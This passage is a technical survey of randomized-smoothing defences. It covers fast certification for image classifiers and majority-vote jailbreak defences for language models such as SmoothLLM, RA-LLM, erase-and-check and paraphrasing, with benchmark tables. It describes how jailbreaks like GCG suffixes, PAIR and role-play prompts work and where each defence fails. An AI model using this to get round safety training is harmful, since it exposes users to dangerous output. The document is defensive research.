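Better statistics can reduce this computation without weakening the guarantee. In 2024 Václav Voráček proposed more efficient confidence bounds, including some that allow sampling to stop early. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues timed this method on ImageNet at 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for the standard procedure. When the classifier was trained with noise, the two methods certified almost the same share of images.

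Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the computation further by replacing the full certificate with a proxy certificate, which gives a weaker guarantee. The system chooses a label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then runs the network on one more copy and approves the image if the score for that label is high enough. This takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

The method sets the threshold for that score by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The threshold must be high enough that the quick test rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects. The rate of such approvals has to be lower than the final target, because an attacker can also raise the chance of approval. For a target of 5% at σ = 0.5, the formula allows them for 2.7% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but only 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With 500 images, the method can't establish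 a rate below about 0.2%, so it can't approve anything at a radius of 0.75.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. For the test that takes less compute, certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and that pass the test.

| L2 radius | Full certificate | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
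| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

The full certificate covers each image separately, apart from a small risk of sampling error. The test that needs less computation gives only an average guarantee. Over many future images, an attacker within the radius can make the system approve a changed label for at most 5% of them. The rate may be higher for a particular class, and the guarantee assumes that future clean images resemble those used to set the threshold. The 5% is also a share of all images, and at a radius of 0.5 the system approved only 29% of them, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be wrong. The measured rate of false approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all images.

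A defender can also run the full certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this took an average of 829 runs per image and approved 72% of the images, slightly more than the full certificate alone. But the guarantee still holds only on average, because some approvals rest on the faster test alone.

Lin and colleagues avoid most runs of the network by approximating the vote. They run the network once on the original image and treat most of it as linear nearby to estimate how Gaussian noise would change the logits. They convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little computation, and they use the share in which the leading label has the highest probability as p_A in the formula for the radius. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small inexpensive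 computer, this reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds with one network.

The paper describes the result as a formal guarantee, but its confidence bound covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the labels of real noisy copies. A separate theorem limits one part of this difference when the logits vary little, but the radius calculation doesn't subtract anything for it.

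The difference can be very large. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certified 8.4% of the images at a radius of 0 and none at 1.0, while the approximation gave 85.4% and 75.2%. The approximation therefore certified many images without a proven majority for the true label among real noisy copies. It also takes its label from one run of an ordinary network, which a small adversarial change can fool. Its radii are estimates, and attacks may succeed well inside them.

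## 2023 to 2026: Majority votes over altered text prompts

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write a response to a text prompt. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. A prompt that makes a model answer such a request anyway is called a jailbreak. In 2023 Andy Zou and other researchers automated the search for jailbreaks with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It keeps the request unchanged and adds a string of characters, mostly gibberish, that makes the model comply.

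The result resembles an adversarial example because the added string changes what the model does, even though a person can still tell that the model should refuse. The main difference is that the change doesn't have to be small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the attacker has no reason to hide the string, which can be longer than the request.

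Letters have no values between them, so a defender can't add Gaussian noise to a prompt and instead changes some of its characters or words in each copy. The vote has only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The share of copies that the model refuses replaces the share that it gives the true label.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues applied majority voting to language models after finding that GCG strings are fragile. The strings worked on 98% of harmful requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2, two open models of the time. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the success rate to below 1%.

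Their defence, SmoothLLM, has four steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap scattered ones for others or overwrite one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack string, or where.
2. The language model responds to every copy.
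3. A separate judge, which can be a simple word check or another model, decides whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

With swapped characters and more than six copies, the success rate of GCG fell below 1% on both models. Two copies with 10% of the characters swapped reduced the rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Image classifiers often need hundreds of copies or more, but a few are enough here because the GCG attack fails on most altered copies. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string.

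The user always receives a response to an altered copy, which makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical tasks, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Larger changes reduce accuracy further. When many characters were changed, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this as a jailbreak. With few copies, more noise could therefore make attacks seem more successful.

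Robey and colleagues' own adaptive attack was no stronger than the ordinary one, but attackers who plan for the vote can weaken the defence, as they can with image classifiers.

### How many characters have to change

To calculate how often the vote succeeds, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack works as long as fewer than k characters of its string have changed, and fails once k or more have. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the string, and SmoothLLM swaps M characters at random positions. The probability that exactly i of them fall inside the string is

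P(X = i) = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

(The paper has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). This looks like a misprint, since the probabilities would then not add up to 1.) The share of copies in which the attack fails is the probability that X is at least k. The chance that SmoothLLM stops the attack can then be calculated from this share as for any majority vote.

The table is for a 200-character prompt whose second half is the attack string, with k = 5. It leaves out the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. Tied votes count as successes for the defender.

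| Characters changed | Copies in which the attack fails | Chance that a vote over 10 copies stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | 63% | 87% |
| 20 | over 99% | almost 100% |

Disabling the string takes at least five changes inside it, so four changes to the prompt can never be enough. With eight changes, only four fall inside the string on average. The vote then usually fails, and with 100 copies it would stop the attack only about 0.3% of the time. Making 20 changes, or altering 10% of the prompt, disables the string in nearly every copy.

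SmoothLLM's guarantee is of a weaker kind than the certified radius for images, which a defender can calculate from the votes alone. Its formula also depends on k, a property of the attack string that a defender can't know if the string is new.

Real strings also don't fail abruptly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of jailbreaks on Llama 2 and Vicuna falls as more characters change. For GCG strings on Llama 2 with random swaps, their fitted curve is

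success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 5.8% after five changes and 4.4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a looser one, that an attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε once k or more characters of its string change. In their example, ε is 5%, k is 6, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that contains a 100-character attack string. The attack then fails in at least about 93% of copies by their formula, and a vote over ten copies almost always stops it.

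That conclusion holds only if every string has at most a 5% chance of surviving. The fitted curve is an average over many prompts and, as with images, an average can hide individual cases in which the vote fails.

### Deleting, masking and rewriting

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence called RA-LLM. If the model answers the full prompt, RA-LLM makes several copies and randomly deletes a share p of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. It rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than a share t of the copies. RA-LLM recognises a refusal by its opening words, such as "I'm sorry", so the model doesn't have to write out full responses.

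Cao and colleagues keep t small, so a minority of refusals can be enough to reject a prompt. They keep it above zero because deletion can also turn a harmless question into one the model can't answer. In their tests on open models, RA-LLM cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 10% or less.

Their theorem relies on copies that lose the whole attack string. Such a copy contains only parts of the original request, which the model will probably refuse. The theorem requires

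refusal share without the string > t + c

where c is the probability that at least one token of the string survives. Since no share can exceed 1, the whole string has to disappear in more than a share t of the copies. If each copy loses 30% of its tokens, a string of five tokens in a 50-token prompt disappears completely in only about 0.14% of copies. GCG strings are often 20 tokens long. The theorem therefore covers very few realistic attacks, and most of RA-LLM's measured success must come from strings that fail after losing only some of their tokens.

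Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method has a much stronger guarantee but doesn't use a majority vote. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the method rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the request itself. Erase-and-check then catches the attack whenever the filter recognises the plain request as harmful, whatever tokens the attacker added.

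With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee detecting 92% of harmful test prompts. With d = 20, the method also labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. DistilBERT, a smaller model that they trained for the task, raised these figures to 100% and 98%. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, because an attacker gains little by making a safe prompt look harmful.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add up to d tokens only at the end of the prompt, d + 1 checks are enough. If the attacker can add them anywhere, the defender has to try every combination of up to d deletions. For a 50-token prompt with up to three added tokens, this takes more than 20,000 checks.

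Self-denoised smoothing masks random words, has the language model fill the gaps and takes a vote over the completed versions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) note in *Breaking the Assumptions* that its guarantee applies to ordinary text classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, when an attacker replaces a limited number of words, but not to jailbreaks.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed voting over rewritten prompts instead, because random character changes reduced the model's usefulness too much. The rewrites include paraphrases, summaries and translations. A paraphrase can drop a meaningless string while keeping the question readable, but this method has no formal guarantee either.

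Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. They first change characters or words at random, then rewrite each copy as normal text, much as denoised smoothing cleans up a noisy image before classification. They prove that a vote over N copies ends in a refusal with probability of at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least

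½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the bound requires a refusal share of 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial calculation requires only about 0.70. Either way, the result shows how a high refusal share helps the vote, not which attacks leave it high. To link the refusal share to the amount of noise, they assume that it rises at a certain minimum rate as the noise gets stronger. This may be true of fragile strings, but nothing guarantees it for other attacks.

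### Prompts that work through their meaning

Many jailbreaks don't contain a fragile string. Some present the request in fluent language as part of a role play or a story, and a few misspelt words don't change its meaning. In SmoothLLM's formula, the "string" is then almost the whole prompt, and k is larger than the number of characters the defender changes, so the changes disable the attack in hardly any of the copies. Changing enough characters to destroy the meaning would make ordinary prompts unreadable too.

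The other methods have similar problems. There is no added suffix for erase-and-check to remove. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve the meaning, which is what makes the attack work. When a model fills the gaps in a masked role play, the most natural words are often close to the attacker's.

PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, so its prompts read like normal text. In the first results, SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

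In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues tested several defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 meaning-based jailbreaks drawn mostly from more than 40 public sources. The attackers did not adapt the prompts to the defences. Without any defence, four of the models refused every prompt. The table gives the attack success rates for the two vulnerable models, one of the resistant models, and the average over all six.

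| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% |

No defence changed the average much. Erase-and-check gave the same average whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the idea that these prompts have no removable string. The result doesn't contradict erase-and-check's certificate, which covers only strings added to a request that the filter recognises.

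Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. They suggest that SmoothLLM's random characters disrupt the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse but leave the attack intact. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't have caused DeepSeek-R1 to answer prompts it would otherwise refuse. The rise from 0% to 11% must have another cause, such as random variation between runs, and other differences of that size may have the same cause. The increase for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, and about one such result would be expected by chance among the study's 30 comparisons. The fall for Granite under self-denoised smoothing is much less likely to be chance (p < 0.001).

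The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. Four undefended models did better on these prompts than Phi-4 or Granite did with any of the defences in the table.

### How the defences fare on newer models

In September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues published a comparison of 16 defences in *SoK*. They ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, using 50 harmful requests for each attack. They also measured how often each defence fully or partly refused 250 safe prompts, and how long responses took. The defence they call "Robust Aligned" appears to be RA-LLM. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves natural-looking prompts.

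| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Average of nine attacks | Safe prompts refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% | 22% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 14 s |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 48% | 20% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59 s |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 46% | 28% | 21.1% | 46.8% | 19 s |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41 s |
| "Robust Aligned" | 0% | 0% | 12% | 6.7% | 100% | 31 s |

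The GCG strings, which SmoothLLM was built to stop, no longer worked on this model even without a defence. SmoothLLM still reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks from 34% to 20%, but the effect varied widely. The success rate of one attack that disguises requests as ciphers fell from 40% to 6%, while that of another that hides them in code fell only from 62% to 60%.

Paraphrasing did far better here than semantic smoothing in the test by Pratap and colleagues. The attacks and models were different, however, and part of the gain came with a loss of usefulness. The model refused a third of the safe prompts, and the quality score for its answers to them fell from 76% to 47%. "Robust Aligned" refused every safe prompt, so its low attack success rates have little practical value.

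SmoothLLM made the models slightly worse at refusing plain harmful requests. The share they answered rose from 2.5% to 8.0% on Llama-3.1 and from 3.7% to 11.5% on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model. Random changes can break an attack string, but they can also make a harmful request harder to recognise. On Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM also increased the response time from 72 to 825 seconds.

When Mia and colleagues gave equal weight to security, usefulness and speed, using no defence ranked among the three best options for both models. That ranking used only plain requests, without any of the nine attacks, so it is a poor guide for a system that faces determined attackers. Both 2026 studies also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

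### Language models with numerical inputs

Randomized smoothing in its original form can still protect a language model if the attacker changes numbers rather than words. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied it to models that look for attacks in network traffic. Each connection is a list of numbers, such as packet sizes and counts, which a program turns into a text prompt. The model labels the connection as normal or a type of attack.

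Li adds Gaussian noise to the numbers before the program writes the prompt. The program and the language model together count as the base classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies. Li adds noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, 14 of 25 in one dataset and 25 of 82 in another, and the certificate covers changes to those features alone.

As with images, the model has to learn to handle the noise. The table shows the share of connections that have both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.05, measured on rescaled features with σ = 0.25.

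| Dataset | Model | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Llama 3 8B | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 8B | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 100% |

The test sets are small, with 160 connections from CIC-IDS-2018 and 120 from HIKARI-2021. A radius of 0.05 is too small to cover an attacker who changes every controllable feature by 0.05. Covering that attacker requires a radius of 0.19 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.25 on HIKARI-2021. At those radii, the noise-trained models certified 55% to 69% of connections on CIC-IDS-2018 and 65% to 100% on HIKARI-2021.

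Limiting the noise to the attacker's features raised certified accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points compared with a separate model that Li trained with noise on every feature. The advantage was larger when Li tested the same model with both kinds of noise, but that model had trained only with noise on the attacker's features. On CIC-IDS-2018, the Llama model abstained on 8% of connections with this noise and on 68% with noise on every feature. Noise on the same number of randomly chosen features did about as well as noise on the attacker's features, though a certificate for random features would not cover the changes an attacker can make.

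On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the same training certified at most 10% of connections. Using four noisy copies of each training example instead of two raised the share to 76% for Llama and 69% for Qwen.
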